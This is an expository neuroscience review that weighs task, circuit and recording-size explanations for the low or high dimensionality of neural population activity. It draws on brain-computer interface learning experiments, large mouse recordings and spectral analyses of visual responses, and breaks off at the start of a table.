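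Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic propose a more direct test. If recurrent connections generate the low-dimensional activity, pairs of neurons with large weights in the leading components should be more strongly connected to each other than average. If external inputs alone drive it, they should not be. Experimenters could check this by imaging neurons in a behaving animal and then measuring the connections between some of them. However, very weak structure in the connections is enough to perform the tasks, so the relationship might be hard to detect. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, say that finding the connectivity that corresponds to a manifold is still a challenge. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and the best-known experiments reward animals for producing activity outside the manifold.

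### Rewarding monkeys for leaving the manifold

A brain-computer interface converts neural activity directly into cursor movement. The experimenters write the conversion rule, called the decoder, so they can choose which patterns of activity will move the cursor to its target. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two rhesus monkeys, J and L, move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets using the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex.

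Each day began with an 80-trial calibration in which the monkey either controlled the cursor or watched it move. The researchers counted spikes in 45-millisecond bins and applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates variation shared among units from variation specific to each one. They kept ten shared patterns, or factors, and called the space they span the intrinsic manifold. Although the name suggests intrinsic dimensionality, ten is the number of linear directions, so it corresponds to embedding dimensionality. The first decoder of the day converted the factors into horizontal and vertical cursor velocity, and the monkeys could use it proficiently.

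The researchers then changed the decoder in one of two ways. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and the cursor moves right when both fire strongly. A within-manifold change might make the cursor move left instead. The monkey can still use its old patterns once it has learned the new rule. An outside-manifold change might make the cursor depend on the difference between their firing rates, which is always close to zero, so the monkey has to learn to fire one neuron without the other. In the experiment, within-manifold changes shuffled the ten factors before they reached the cursor, while outside-manifold changes shuffled the units before the decoder calculated the factors.

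Monkey J had 600 trials to learn each new decoder and monkey L had 400. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a full return to earlier performance). They analysed 42 sessions with within-manifold changes and 54 with outside-manifold changes. The monkeys regained proficient control after within-manifold changes but remained impaired after outside-manifold changes.

The aftereffects were consistent with this. When the original decoder returned after a within-manifold session, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it, as expected if they had adapted to the new rule. They showed no such impairment after an outside-manifold session. The difference in learning was present from the earliest sessions, and the monkeys did not get better at learning during the study.

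Sadtler and colleagues also checked whether the outside-manifold decoders were harder for some other reason. They matched the within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders for how much they impaired performance at first, how far the new control plane was from the old one, and how much individual units would have to change their preferred directions. Hand movements were minimal with both types. For monkey J, the outside-manifold changes shuffled 39 units on average, which gave far more possible decoders than shuffling ten factors. For monkey L, the researchers shuffled ten groups of units instead, so each type had 3,628,800 possible decoders.

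### Could the task still explain the result?

The manifold came from a short calibration task with eight targets, and the theory of neural task complexity (NTC) predicts that such a task will produce few dimensions. When Sadtler and colleagues later estimated the best number of factors for each day, the estimates averaged 9.8 and ranged from 4 to 16. Gao and colleagues' NTC values for reaching in eight directions were 8.6 and 10.5. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because factor analysis of unaveraged spike counts is a different measure from the participation ratio of averaged activity. Even so, a manifold of about ten dimensions is not obviously smaller than the task would allow. Sadtler and colleagues decline to make claims about the true dimensionality of motor cortex, partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing.

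But the NTC limits only the number of dimensions, not their directions in state space. An outside-manifold decoder still used two dimensions to control the cursor, and the monkey still had to reach the same eight targets. If the task had been the only thing keeping activity on the manifold, a reward for leaving it should have been enough to change the activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something besides the task determines which patterns a monkey can readily produce.

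This result is weaker evidence that the total number of available patterns is small. Motor cortex might use fifty dimensions over a monkey's whole range of behaviour and only ten of them to move a cursor. A shuffled decoder would probably overlap with some of the other forty. The monkey's failure to use that overlap counts somewhat against this possibility, but a monkey sitting in a chair might be unable to produce a pattern that normally occurs when it climbs. Equalising the number of possible decoders for monkey L doesn't solve this problem, because the monkey has to find a workable pattern of activity rather than search a list of decoders.

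The experiment also doesn't show where the constraint is. A monkey might adapt to a new decoder by re-aiming. If intending to move left sends the cursor right, the monkey can intend to move left whenever it wants the cursor to go right. This works for many within-manifold changes, because they only rearrange the effects of familiar commands. It usually fails for outside-manifold changes, because no familiar command produces the right activity. In simulations, re-aiming reproduces the difference between the two types of decoder even when the model of motor cortex has random connections. The limit in those simulations comes from the small number of commands that reach the network, so the monkeys' failure need not be due to connections within motor cortex that favour a few patterns.

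In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a simulated network learned to reach eight targets, and the modellers then altered how its activity controlled the output. Outside-manifold changes caused larger errors than within-manifold changes whether or not the model confined activity to a manifold, so large errors immediately after a change are weak evidence of a constraint. Sadtler and colleagues' result is more informative because both types of change impaired the monkeys equally at first, but the monkeys differed in how much they recovered from each.

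### Hours of practice and weeks of practice

In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) examined how activity in motor cortex reorganises during short-term learning. They found that the monkeys kept much the same repertoire of activity patterns but associated them with different cursor movements. This finding fits Byron Yu's explanation to Quanta Magazine (2018) that within-manifold tasks are easier because their demands are consistent with the underlying neural structure. It also fits re-aiming, which reuses old patterns in the same way.

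Sadtler and colleagues suspected that monkeys might learn outside-manifold decoders with several days of practice, and that the manifold might have to expand or rotate for them to do so. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn these more difficult decoders, but needed many thousands of trials instead of a few hundred. The original result therefore describes a limit on what a monkey can learn in a few hours, which it can eventually overcome.

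Training complicates the contrast between circuit and task. Laboratory animals often train for weeks or months before recordings begin, long enough for practice to alter the activity patterns available to them. A circuit might therefore confine activity during a recording partly because the animal has spent so long on one simple task. Researchers disagree about what changes over days of practice. The connections within motor cortex could change, or the animal could learn to drive it with a wider range of commands. Simulated networks can learn to use outside-manifold decoders in the second way, without changing their internal connections.

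### Running activity backwards

A circuit could also constrain the order in which patterns occur. Network models have long assumed that connections shape how activity unfolds over time, which implies that an animal should find it hard to alter the usual sequence. Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) tested this with a brain-computer interface in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*. They identified the natural time courses of activity in monkeys' motor cortex and challenged the monkeys to violate them, in one version by going through a natural sequence in reverse.

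They could not readily do it. In a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) concludes that patterns of activity over time cannot change rapidly. She suggests that these dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

Neither the NTC nor the dimensionality of the activity can account for this failure. A reversed trajectory passes through the same points in state space, so it has the same covariance matrix and participation ratio. It is also equally smooth, so its correlation length and NTC are unchanged. The dynamics of the network are a natural candidate for the source of the monkeys' difficulty. But motor cortex receives continual sensory feedback, including information about the cursor, so the constraint could belong to a larger loop through the body and other brain areas.

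By the same argument, the result does not show that the circuit lowers dimensionality, because a circuit that could run its activity in both directions would have the same dimensionality as one that could run it in only one. The experiment by Oby and colleagues matters more for interpreting the NTC. If the circuit controls the order in which patterns occur, it probably also affects how quickly one pattern gives way to the next, and therefore the correlation length τ on which the NTC depends. A low NTC might then be partly due to the circuit, even when activity comes close to the limit.

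### The same manifold in different tasks

If connections determine the manifold, it should stay in place when the animal changes task. Gallego, Perich and colleagues tested this in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018). They recorded from three monkeys with electrodes in the hand area of primary motor cortex and identified 66 units per session on average. In one set of tasks, the monkeys controlled a cursor by moving the wrist freely, moving it against an elastic load, or pushing without moving it. In the other, they either squeezed a tube or picked up a ball, carried it and dropped it.

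Individual units behaved very differently from task to task, with an average correlation between a unit's activity in different tasks of 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. For each task, the researchers used PCA to find a 12-dimensional manifold, which captured about 73% of the variance. They compared these manifolds using principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the two closest directions in the two manifolds, and each later angle is between the closest remaining pair at right angles to the earlier ones. The angles are all 0 degrees if the manifolds are identical and all 90 degrees if they are completely perpendicular.

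The three smallest angles averaged 8.4, 11.3 and 15.1 degrees. To set thresholds for significant similarity, Gallego and colleagues created artificial data that preserved the structure of the activity over time and across targets but not the relationships between neurons. The thresholds for the same three angles averaged 31.0, 38.9 and 44.6 degrees. A manifold from one task captured 83% as much of the variance in another task as that task's own manifold did. The results were similar for manifolds of between 8 and 15 dimensions.

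Gallego and colleagues argue that if the patterns were only by-products of task constraints, they would be unlikely to persist so well when the task changed. The NTC alone cannot explain the alignment because it does not predict a manifold's orientation. Two unrelated tasks, each with 12-dimensional activity, could together occupy 24 dimensions, but the observed overlap means that switching tasks added far fewer than 12 new dimensions.

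But these tasks were related. Within each set, the monkey used the same hand in trials with a similar structure, and the wrist tasks also had similarly arranged targets. When the researchers separated activity recorded during the wrist tasks into patterns that depended on the task and patterns that didn't, the task-independent patterns accounted for 65.5% of the variance in monkey C and 59.0% in monkey J. Those patterns followed either progress through the trial or the direction of the target, both of which the tasks had in common.

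Gallego and colleagues addressed part of this objection by recording muscle activity. Muscle patterns were much less well aligned across tasks than neural patterns, so similar muscle commands can't fully explain the result. Shared timing and goals remain possible explanations. They also did not compare the wrist tasks with the grasping tasks, because the recordings came from different monkeys or different electrode arrays. They only conjecture that the wrist and grasping manifolds would be similar too.

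An earlier comparison of reaching and treadmill walking in mice gave the opposite result. The two manifolds were orthogonal, meaning that they shared no directions, so a recording of both behaviours would have more dimensions than a recording of either one. Gallego and colleagues respond that the difference is not surprising, because motor cortex is less directly involved in walking than in reaching. That may explain why the manifolds differ, but a manifold measured during one behaviour still need not include all the activity the same neurons can produce. *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* likewise concludes that researchers need more diverse movements to find out how many dimensions the arm and hand movements of primates occupy.

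## The case that activity is high-dimensional when enough neurons are recorded

Some neuroscientists doubt that neural activity has few dimensions, which the task and circuit explanations both accept. A recording of a hundred neurons can't reveal more than a hundred dimensions, and noise hides many of those. Averaging across trials then removes activity that the task does not control. The low dimension counts may therefore reflect small recordings and heavy averaging. Alipasha Vaziri, a neuroscientist at Rockefeller University, suggests in the university's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier assumptions about dimensionality may have arisen because researchers couldn't record enough neurons.

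### Ten thousand neurons in a mouse with no task

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded from the visual cortex of mice that had no task to perform. Each mouse had its head held still but could run on a ball floating on air. An infrared camera filmed the mouse as it whisked, sniffed and moved its face freely. Six of the nine sessions took place in darkness and the other three in front of a grey screen.

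The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires. A microscope scanned the tissue at eleven depths about every 400 milliseconds and recorded an average of 11,262 neurons per session. That scanning rate is too slow to follow individual spikes, so the researchers analysed activity in bins of about 1.2 seconds.

The strongest shared pattern was a slow alternation between two large groups of neurons, which followed the animal's arousal. Running speed, whisking and pupil size together explained about half the variance of the first principal component. Arousal alone would add only about one dimension. Stringer and colleagues could not use ordinary PCA to count the weaker shared patterns, because it produces many components even from pure noise.

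### Telling a shared signal from noise

Stringer and colleagues' method, shared variance component analysis (SVCA), relies on the fact that noise private to one neuron can't predict the activity of another. They split the neurons into two sets by dividing the field of view into 16 strips, each 60 micrometres wide, and assigning alternate strips to each set. Each strip included neurons at all depths, so cells directly above or below each other stayed in the same set. Otherwise, blurred light from one cell could have leaked into the other's recording and made the two sets look correlated. They also divided the session into alternating 72-second blocks, using half for training and half for testing.

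They used the training blocks to calculate the covariance between every neuron in one set and every neuron in the other. They then looked for a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums covaried as strongly as possible. As in PCA, each later pair of sums covaries as strongly as possible while staying orthogonal to the earlier pairs.

With thousands of neurons, some combinations will match by chance. The test blocks expose these matches. The researchers kept the weights fixed and calculated the same two sums, f and g, at times that had played no part in choosing the weights. The reliable share of the variance is

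reliable share = covariance of f and g / average of their two variances

Suppose f and g contain the same signal, with a variance of 3, and each also contains independent noise, with a variance of 1. Their covariance is 3 and each has a total variance of 4, so the reliable share is 75%. A pair that matched only by chance during training would have a share close to zero.

The reliable share fell slowly, from 97% for the first component to about 50% for the 50th and 9% for the 512th. The first 128 components held 86% of all the reliable variance, and the three measures of arousal explained only 16% of that variance. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the activity had at least 100 linear dimensions and possibly many more. Because the reliable share never dropped sharply, the exact number depends on how small a share an analyst accepts.

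The face video accounted for some of these dimensions. The researchers reduced the motion in each frame to 1,000 numbers and used them to predict the neural activity. Predictions improved with each added dimension of facial motion up to about 16, which together explained 31% of the reliable variance. The remaining reliable variance could reflect movements that the camera missed, or internal variables such as motivation.

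Stringer and colleagues also found high-dimensional activity beyond visual cortex, using electrodes instead of imaging. They placed eight probes across the forebrain and midbrain of three other mice, which could turn a wheel with their front paws, and recorded between 1,462 and 2,668 units at once. There were too few units per area for SVCA, so they predicted each neuron's activity from that of others some distance away. Spontaneous activity again spanned at least 128 dimensions.

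### Up to a million neurons

Stringer and colleagues needed thousands of neurons to characterise hundreds of dimensions, and the later components became more reliable with more neurons. They expected larger recordings to reveal still more dimensions. Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*. They used a microscope developed in Vaziri's laboratory that can image neurons across the mouse's cortex almost simultaneously. The mice ran on a treadmill, groomed and otherwise behaved as they pleased while several cameras filmed them from different angles.

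The number of reliable dimensions kept growing as more neurons were recorded. Manley and colleagues found that half the neural variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour, while the other half was spread over many more dimensions with no immediate behavioural correlates. Rockefeller University reports that there were thousands of dimensions in total and that more than 90% were unconnected to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input.

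This is a larger role for behaviour than the 31% that Stringer and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The 31% is the share of reliable variance that facial movements could predict. A dimension can be related to behaviour even when behaviour predicts only part of its variance, so the two results are compatible.

"Unbounded" here means that the count had not levelled off within the range of the recordings. It might keep rising for two reasons. The first is that larger recordings make it easier to detect weak signals that are also present in smaller ones. Suppose a shared signal accounts for 0.1% of each neuron's variance and the rest is independent noise. When the activity of 100 neurons is added together, the signal makes up about 9% of the variance of the sum. With 10,000 neurons it makes up 91%, because the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels.

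Second, additional neurons could carry signals absent from the original sample. Whether they do depends on how the signals are arranged in space. *Structure of spontaneous activity in mouse visual cortex* (Haydaroglu, 2025) reports on simultaneous recordings of more than 30,000 cells in awake mice. Correlations between cells decayed over about a millimetre, and the activity consisted of a few strong dimensions shared across the tissue and many weaker local ones. If most dimensions are local, imaging a wider area will reveal new ones that a recording of a single small patch could not contain.

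Evidence is mixed on whether the higher dimensions of neural activity are spatially local. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports high-dimensional activity in small clusters of neighbouring neurons after accounting for running, grooming and other behaviour. But Manley and colleagues describe the higher dimensions they found as fine-grained and cortex-wide, and Stringer and colleagues found little relation between a neuron's place in the pattern of correlations and its position in the tissue.

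The length of a recording also limits how many dimensions can be counted, because the recorded activity can't span more dimensions than there are time bins. A two-hour session has 6,000 bins of 1.2 seconds, and SVCA would use 3,000 of them for training. To count many thousands of dimensions, researchers would need longer sessions or shorter bins, as well as more neurons.

*Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons were enough to find the dominant patterns of shared variability in recordings from primate visual cortex and in simulated networks, and that these patterns generalised to larger parts of the network. But recordings this small miss the long series of weak dimensions after the dominant ones.

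### Why the participation ratio levels off

Wang, Mai and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. They imaged nearly the whole brain of larval zebrafish ten times a second, for about 15 minutes per fish. A gel held each fish's head but left its eyes and tail free. Five fish tried to hunt a single-celled organism that the researchers steered with magnets, and a sixth behaved spontaneously. The researchers analyzed about 2,000 small regions per fish, each probably containing several neurons.

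When Wang and colleagues analysed larger and larger random samples of these regions, the participation ratio rose and then levelled off. The reason lies in the denominator of the participation ratio, which adds up the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix. With N neurons, there are N variances on the diagonal and N(N − 1) covariances elsewhere, so the covariances dominate the denominator once N is large. The numerator and denominator then both grow as N², and the ratio approaches

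D = (mean variance)² / (mean squared covariance)

In the earlier example, where every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 100. The ratio rises from about 91 with a thousand neurons to 99 with ten thousand, and recording a million would raise it by less than one.

The participation ratio levels off only if the mean squared covariance stays roughly constant as the number of recorded neurons, N, grows. In some standard network models, where excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, the mean squared covariance instead shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the participation ratio grows without limit.

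Dahmen and colleagues checked this in the frontal cortex of mice. They took random samples of 275 neurons, used the covariances in each sample to predict the participation ratio of much larger populations, and compared the predictions with measurements from up to 10,000 neurons. On average, the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction. In their electrode recordings from visual cortex, the extrapolated ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons.

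They also simulated two networks, one with strong recurrent connections and one with weak ones. In samples of a few hundred neurons or fewer, the participation ratio grew similarly in both, but at larger sizes it levelled off only in the strongly connected network. Growth in a small recording is therefore a poor guide to whether the ratio would level off in a larger one. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* reports that dimensionality in the taste cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, which is compatible with either outcome.

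The plateau is compatible with the growing count of reliable dimensions because the participation ratio gives little weight to dimensions with low variance. In Stringer and colleagues' data, the reliable variance of the nth component fell roughly as n to the power −1.14. If it followed this rule exactly, the participation ratio would be about 12 for the first 128 components and about 17 for the first 1,024, so eight times as many reliable dimensions would raise it by only about half. According to Wang and colleagues, Manley and colleagues' estimates based on PCA also levelled off, so the plateau and the growing count can appear in the same data.

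Wang and colleagues infer from the plateau that the brain encodes experiences, sensations and thoughts in a finite set of dimensions. The plateau does not establish this, because a participation ratio of 100 is compatible with thousands of weaker dimensions, some of which the brain might use.

The height of the plateau also depends on noise. When activity has not been averaged, each neuron's variance includes its private noise, which increases the numerator of the participation ratio but does not change the covariances between neurons. If half of every neuron's variance is private noise, the limiting participation ratio is four times what it would be for the shared activity alone. Dahmen and colleagues find participation ratios in the hundreds, but this does not mean that the neurons share hundreds of signals.

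### A model of which neurons are in the sample

Wang and colleagues developed a model to explain where the covariances come from. It places each neuron at a random point in an abstract "functional space", in which neurons with similar activity are close together. The correlation between two neurons depends only on the distance x between them:

f(x) = (1 + x²/ε²)^(−μ/2)

At large distances, the correlation falls off as x to the power −μ, and the constant ε sets the distance at which this decline begins. The researchers then scale the correlations by how variable each neuron is. When the decline is slow, the model also reproduces the finding that the eigenvalues of a random sample, plotted against their rank divided by the number of neurons, fall on nearly the same curve whatever the sample size. It does not reproduce this when the decline is rapid, as with a bell curve or an exponential.

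The model also predicts how the participation ratio depends on the way experimenters choose neurons. If they pick neurons at random from the whole brain, it levels off. If they start with one cluster of similar neurons and gradually include less similar ones, it keeps growing until they have recorded everything. Imaging an expanding patch of tissue falls between these cases, depending on how closely a neuron's physical position matches its functional position. If R is the correlation between the two and k is the fraction of neurons recorded, then

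D(patch) ≈ (1 − R² + k²R²)^(μ/d) × D(random)

where d is the number of dimensions of the functional space. Suppose that μ/d is 0.5 and the patch contains a tenth of the neurons. If physical and functional position matched perfectly, the patch would have a tenth of the dimensionality of a random sample. In the fish, the strongest correlation between them averaged about 0.34, which would give the patch about 94% of the dimensionality of the random sample. An expanding patch could therefore show dimensionality growing without apparent limit in a brain area where similar neurons lie close together, but the effect should be small in zebrafish.

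The paper's reviewers at eLife called the model an important advance but questioned what the findings meant. They pointed out that relatively simple mechanisms with little relevance to computation had explained most earlier findings of this type, and asked whether a model in which a slowly varying signal drives the whole population would fit as well. Wang and colleagues simulated such a model. It reproduced some of the scale invariance when they grouped similar neurons but not when they sampled neurons at random, which rules out one simple explanation but not others.

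The reviewers also didn't see why the participation ratio should level off. They calculated from the model's formula for the eigenvalues that the ratio should grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues replied that the formula holds only for large eigenvalues, and argued that the ratio has a ceiling. If the neurons' average variance is 1, the eigenvalues of N neurons add up to N. In their model, the largest eigenvalue also grows in proportion to N, so the first component accounts for a fixed share c of the variance. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then at least c²N², and the participation ratio can't exceed N²/(c²N²), or 1/c². A first component with 20% of the variance would limit the participation ratio to 25, however many reliable dimensions came after it.

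### Do these results contradict the NTC bound?

The NTC limits the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity in a defined task. A recording of a mouse running on a ball has no trials to average and no fixed range of situations, so the bound doesn't apply in its usual form. One could treat the whole session as a single long trial, but the limit would then be very high. A two-hour session would have an NTC of 0.8 × 7,200, or roughly 5,700, with a correlation length of one second, and about 570 with a correlation length of ten seconds.

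Manley and colleagues' main result is also a count of reliable dimensions, and the NTC does not limit that count. Even if the participation ratio in a task stays below the NTC, the activity could have any number of additional dimensions with little variance.

An experiment by Stringer and colleagues shows how low-dimensional averages can coexist with high-dimensional ongoing activity. They showed mice 32 photographs, 90 to 114 times each, and the mice moved about as much as they did without the pictures. The average responses to 32 pictures can occupy at most 32 dimensions. But activity related to behaviour continued throughout, with a variance about 1.4 times its level during grey-screen periods. It overlapped with the responses to the pictures along only one dimension, along which the activity of most neurons rose or fell together. If behaviour is independent from one repeat to the next,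 averaging removes nearly all of this variance. An analyst who looked only at the averages would find at most 32 dimensions and miss most of the neurons' other activity.

These recordings therefore contradict the broad claim that cortical activity as a whole has only about ten dimensions. They do not refute Gao and colleagues' narrower prediction that the averaged activity of all the neurons in a monkey's motor cortex would have about ten dimensions during simple reaching. Testing that prediction would require recording far more neurons while an animal performed a repeated task. The recordings also fit the idea that external demands restrict activity, because in the rats' taste cortex, as the number of neurons increased, dimensionality grew faster between trials than during responses to stimuli.

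### Dimensions with no known function

Even if the extra dimensions are real, they may not matter. SVCA shows that two groups of neurons share a signal, but not that any other part of the brain uses it. Vaziri says of the activity with no behavioural correlates, "We still don't know, but it's definitely a signal that is distinct from noise", and suggests that it could reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

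Haydaroglu's abstract suggests that high-dimensional activity could arise from only a few independent inputs. It describes a simulated network whose neurons connect mainly to their neighbours and respond linearly to their inputs. Given a few independent inputs, the network produced high-dimensional activity with a structure in space and time similar to the mouse recordings. Delays are one way this can happen. When an irregular signal spreads through a network, distant neurons receive it later, and copies with different delays count as separate dimensions even though they carry the same information. On this account, the few global dimensions may reflect arousal and the rest may be "reverberations".

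This would also weaken an argument based on the resources the brain uses. Vaziri's group wondered why evolution would favour such a resource-intensive way of encoding so few signals, and thousands of additional signals would seem to explain it. But if the additional dimensions are an unavoidable result of connecting neurons to their neighbours, the resources they require are not evidence that they are useful. The model shows that a few inputs are sufficient to produce this kind of activity, but it does not show that the mouse's brain works this way.

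The absence of behavioural correlates is weak evidence in either direction. Cameras record posture and movement, so they can't detect a memory or a plan that the animal doesn't act on. A signal might also affect behaviour only later. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding patterns that rotate through state space, even when they account for little variance. The method identified one such pattern in mice at rest, without any task. When a cue later arrived at a random time, the phase of this rotation predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever.

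This is a correlation involving one rotational pattern and can't be generalised to the thousands of dimensions in Manley and colleagues' recordings. A stronger test would be to disturb activity along some weaker dimensions, leave the dominant ones alone, and see whether the animal behaves or learns differently.

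## Does dimensionality rise when stimuli and tasks become richer?

If simple tasks keep measured dimensionality low, richer tasks should raise it. Gao and colleagues could only divide their reaching task into smaller pieces, so they could not test this prediction. Vision experiments can test it, because researchers can easily show an animal thousands of different pictures and compare the responses with those to a much simpler set.

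### Responses to 2,800 photographs

Kenneth Harris's group made this comparison in mice in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). The mice saw about 2,800 photographs of birds, cats, insects and other subjects while a microscope recorded roughly 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and the sequence ran twice. The mice could run on a floating ball but did not have to respond to the photographs.

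Two showings are too few to average out the noise, so the researchers used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA). This method finds the principal components in one showing and measures how strongly the two showings covary along each component. As in SVCA, the covariance estimates only the variance of the shared signal, which here comes from the pictures.

This variance followed a power law, in which the nth component had about 1/n of the first component's variance. If 10,000 components followed this rule exactly, the participation ratio would be about 58, and the first 900 or so components would account for 75% of the variance. Both numbers are far above the 12 or fewer dimensions in Gao and colleagues' survey of simpler experiments.

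The responses still followed a power law after the researchers "whitened" the photographs, which evens out the strength of coarse and fine detail. They ran this test because the power law might have come from the photographs themselves. In a natural scene, broad patches of light and dark account for most of the contrast, and finer details account for progressively less.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to one for natural scenes in macaque primary visual cortex, but from only 166 neurons. In people viewing natural scenes, brain scans show variance falling as a power law over four orders of magnitude of dimensions. Each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so this result does not give the number of dimensions at the level of individual cells. It is still evidence against the view, described in *Universal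 scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, that successive stages of visual processing discard dimensions until only a few remain to guide behaviour.

### Why simpler stimuli should give steeper spectra

Harris's group also proved a limit on how slowly the variance can fall. It assumes that responses are smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the stimulus produces only a tiny change in activity. If the stimuli vary along d independent dimensions and the variance of the nth component falls as n to the power −α, then α must be greater than

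1 + 2/d

The reason is easiest to see with drifting gratings, which are patterns of moving stripes. Suppose only their direction changes, so d is 1. The population's response can be written as a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the direction goes through a full circle. A wave that repeats k times changes k times as fast as the first, so its contribution to the squared speed of the response is k² times its variance. If the variance falls as k to the power −α, the total contribution is finite only if α is greater than 3.

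With more stimulus dimensions, there are more waves at each frequency. About kᵈ waves have frequencies up to k, so the nth wave has a frequency of roughly n to the power 1/d. The sum to check is then

1^(2/d − α) + 2^(2/d − α) + 3^(2/d − α) + …

It is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. Photographs can vary in thousands of ways, so d is large and the lower limit on α is barely above 1.

To test the prediction, Harris's group restricted natural images to eight or four dimensions and also showed drifting gratings.

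| Stimuli | Stimulus dimensions (d) | Lower limit on α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Thousands | Just above 1 | 1.04 |
| Restricted images | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Restricted images | 4 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Drifting gratings | 1 | 3.00 | 3.51 |

Simpler stimuli produce steeper spectra. If the spectra for the restricted images followed their power laws exactly, their participation ratios would be about 6 and 4, compared with 58 for a 1/n spectrum. These figures are approximate because the first few components may not follow the same power law as the rest.

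This is strong evidence for the task-simplicity view, because the experimenters changed only the stimuli. The mice had no task in any condition, and comparing two showings removes most of the activity related to running or arousal, which usually differs between showings. The gratings moved, though, so they differed from the photographs in more than dimensionality. The restricted images avoid that problem, and their exponents also rise as d falls.

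Like neural task complexity (NTC), the limit depends on both smoothness and the range of the stimuli. But the NTC limits the participation ratio directly, while the exponent describes how the weaker components decline. The number of pictures is a very loose limit on dimensionality. Treating 2,800 photographs as separate conditions gives an NTC of 2,800, so a participation ratio of 58 is only 2% of the maximum.

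### A bias in the estimate

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that the photographs do not produce a 1/n spectrum. They object that cvPCA chooses its components from responses that contain both signal and noise, so noise can pull the components away from the directions in which the signal varies most.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and the noise is very strong along the diagonal between them. The first component will then lie close to that diagonal. The signal's variance is 2.5 along both diagonals, so cvPCA would report two equal values instead of 4 and 1, making the spectrum look flatter than it is. In simulations based on the mouse recordings, cvPCA consistently underestimated α.

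Pospisil and Pillow's method estimates the spectrum's moments (the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue, the average cubed eigenvalue and so on) without choosing directions. In the example, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have the same average as two eigenvalues of 2.5, but their average square is 8.5 instead of 6.25. Combining responses to the same pictures from different showings gives unbiased estimates of the moments, because the noise is independent between showings. The researchers then look for a spectrum whose moments match the estimates.

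In a re-analysis of seven of the original recordings with photographs, a single power law fitted poorly, and two power laws joined together fitted better in every recording. The variance fell slowly over about the first ten components, with an exponent of around 0.5, and then faster, with an average exponent of 1.20, compared with the average of 1.01 from cvPCA.

The new spectrum makes the responses lower-dimensional by one measure and higher-dimensional by another. Reaching 75% of the variance takes an average of 357 components, compared with 902 under a 1/n spectrum. But the participation ratio is nearly 100, which is 1.68 times as high as under a 1/n spectrum, because the first ten components, which together hold about 30% of the variance, are more equal in strength. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes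 the representation as substantially lower-dimensional, which is true of the number of components needed to reach 75% of the variance but not of the participation ratio in the preprint.

The re-analysis also weakens the claim that mouse visual cortex is as high-dimensional as smoothness allows, because an exponent of 1.20 is well above the limit for photographs. That exponent doesn't contradict the limit, but Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the visual input and in the neurons might explain the spectrum without a smoothness constraint.

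The re-analysis did not include the gratings or the restricted images, so the evidence that the exponent depends on stimulus dimension still comes from cvPCA. That dependence would probably hold after correction, because the exponents keep the same order when the corrected value for photographs is used (1.20, then 1.49, 1.65 and 3.51). If cvPCA also underestimated the last three, the true gaps would be wider. A 20% correction is much too small to remove the difference between photographs and gratings, but the difference between photographs and eight-dimensional images is less secure.

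### Gratings, photographs and a blank screen

Newer recordings and another method also support the difference between gratings and photographs. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, recorded about 19,000 neurons per session in the visual cortex of awake mice. They showed 320 gratings 2 to 14 times each and 1,866 photographs twice each. They also recorded 10 to 15 minutes of spontaneous activity without stimuli.

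They wanted to find out how many underlying variables drive the neurons. A few variables can produce activity in many linear directions if neurons respond nonlinearly. Suppose the underlying state is a point moving round a circle, which two coordinates can describe, and each neuron switches on for half of the circle, starting at its own angle. Schmutz and colleagues proved that in a large network of this type, variance falls as n to the power −2 and never reaches zero. The decay exponent of 2 is below the limit of 3 for smooth responses to a single angle, but that limit doesn't apply here because the neurons switch on and off abruptly.

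For the mouse data, the researchers trained a network to predict the activity of 1,000 neurons from that of 500 others. The network passes all its information through a small number of variables, called latents, and predicts each neuron's activity by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the latents. For gratings and photographs, the activity of the two groups of neurons came from different showings of the same stimulus, which removed fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus. The researchers then counted how many latents they needed to reach 95% of the variance their models could explain, and did the same with a linear model.

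| Condition | Linear dimensions | Latents in the nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
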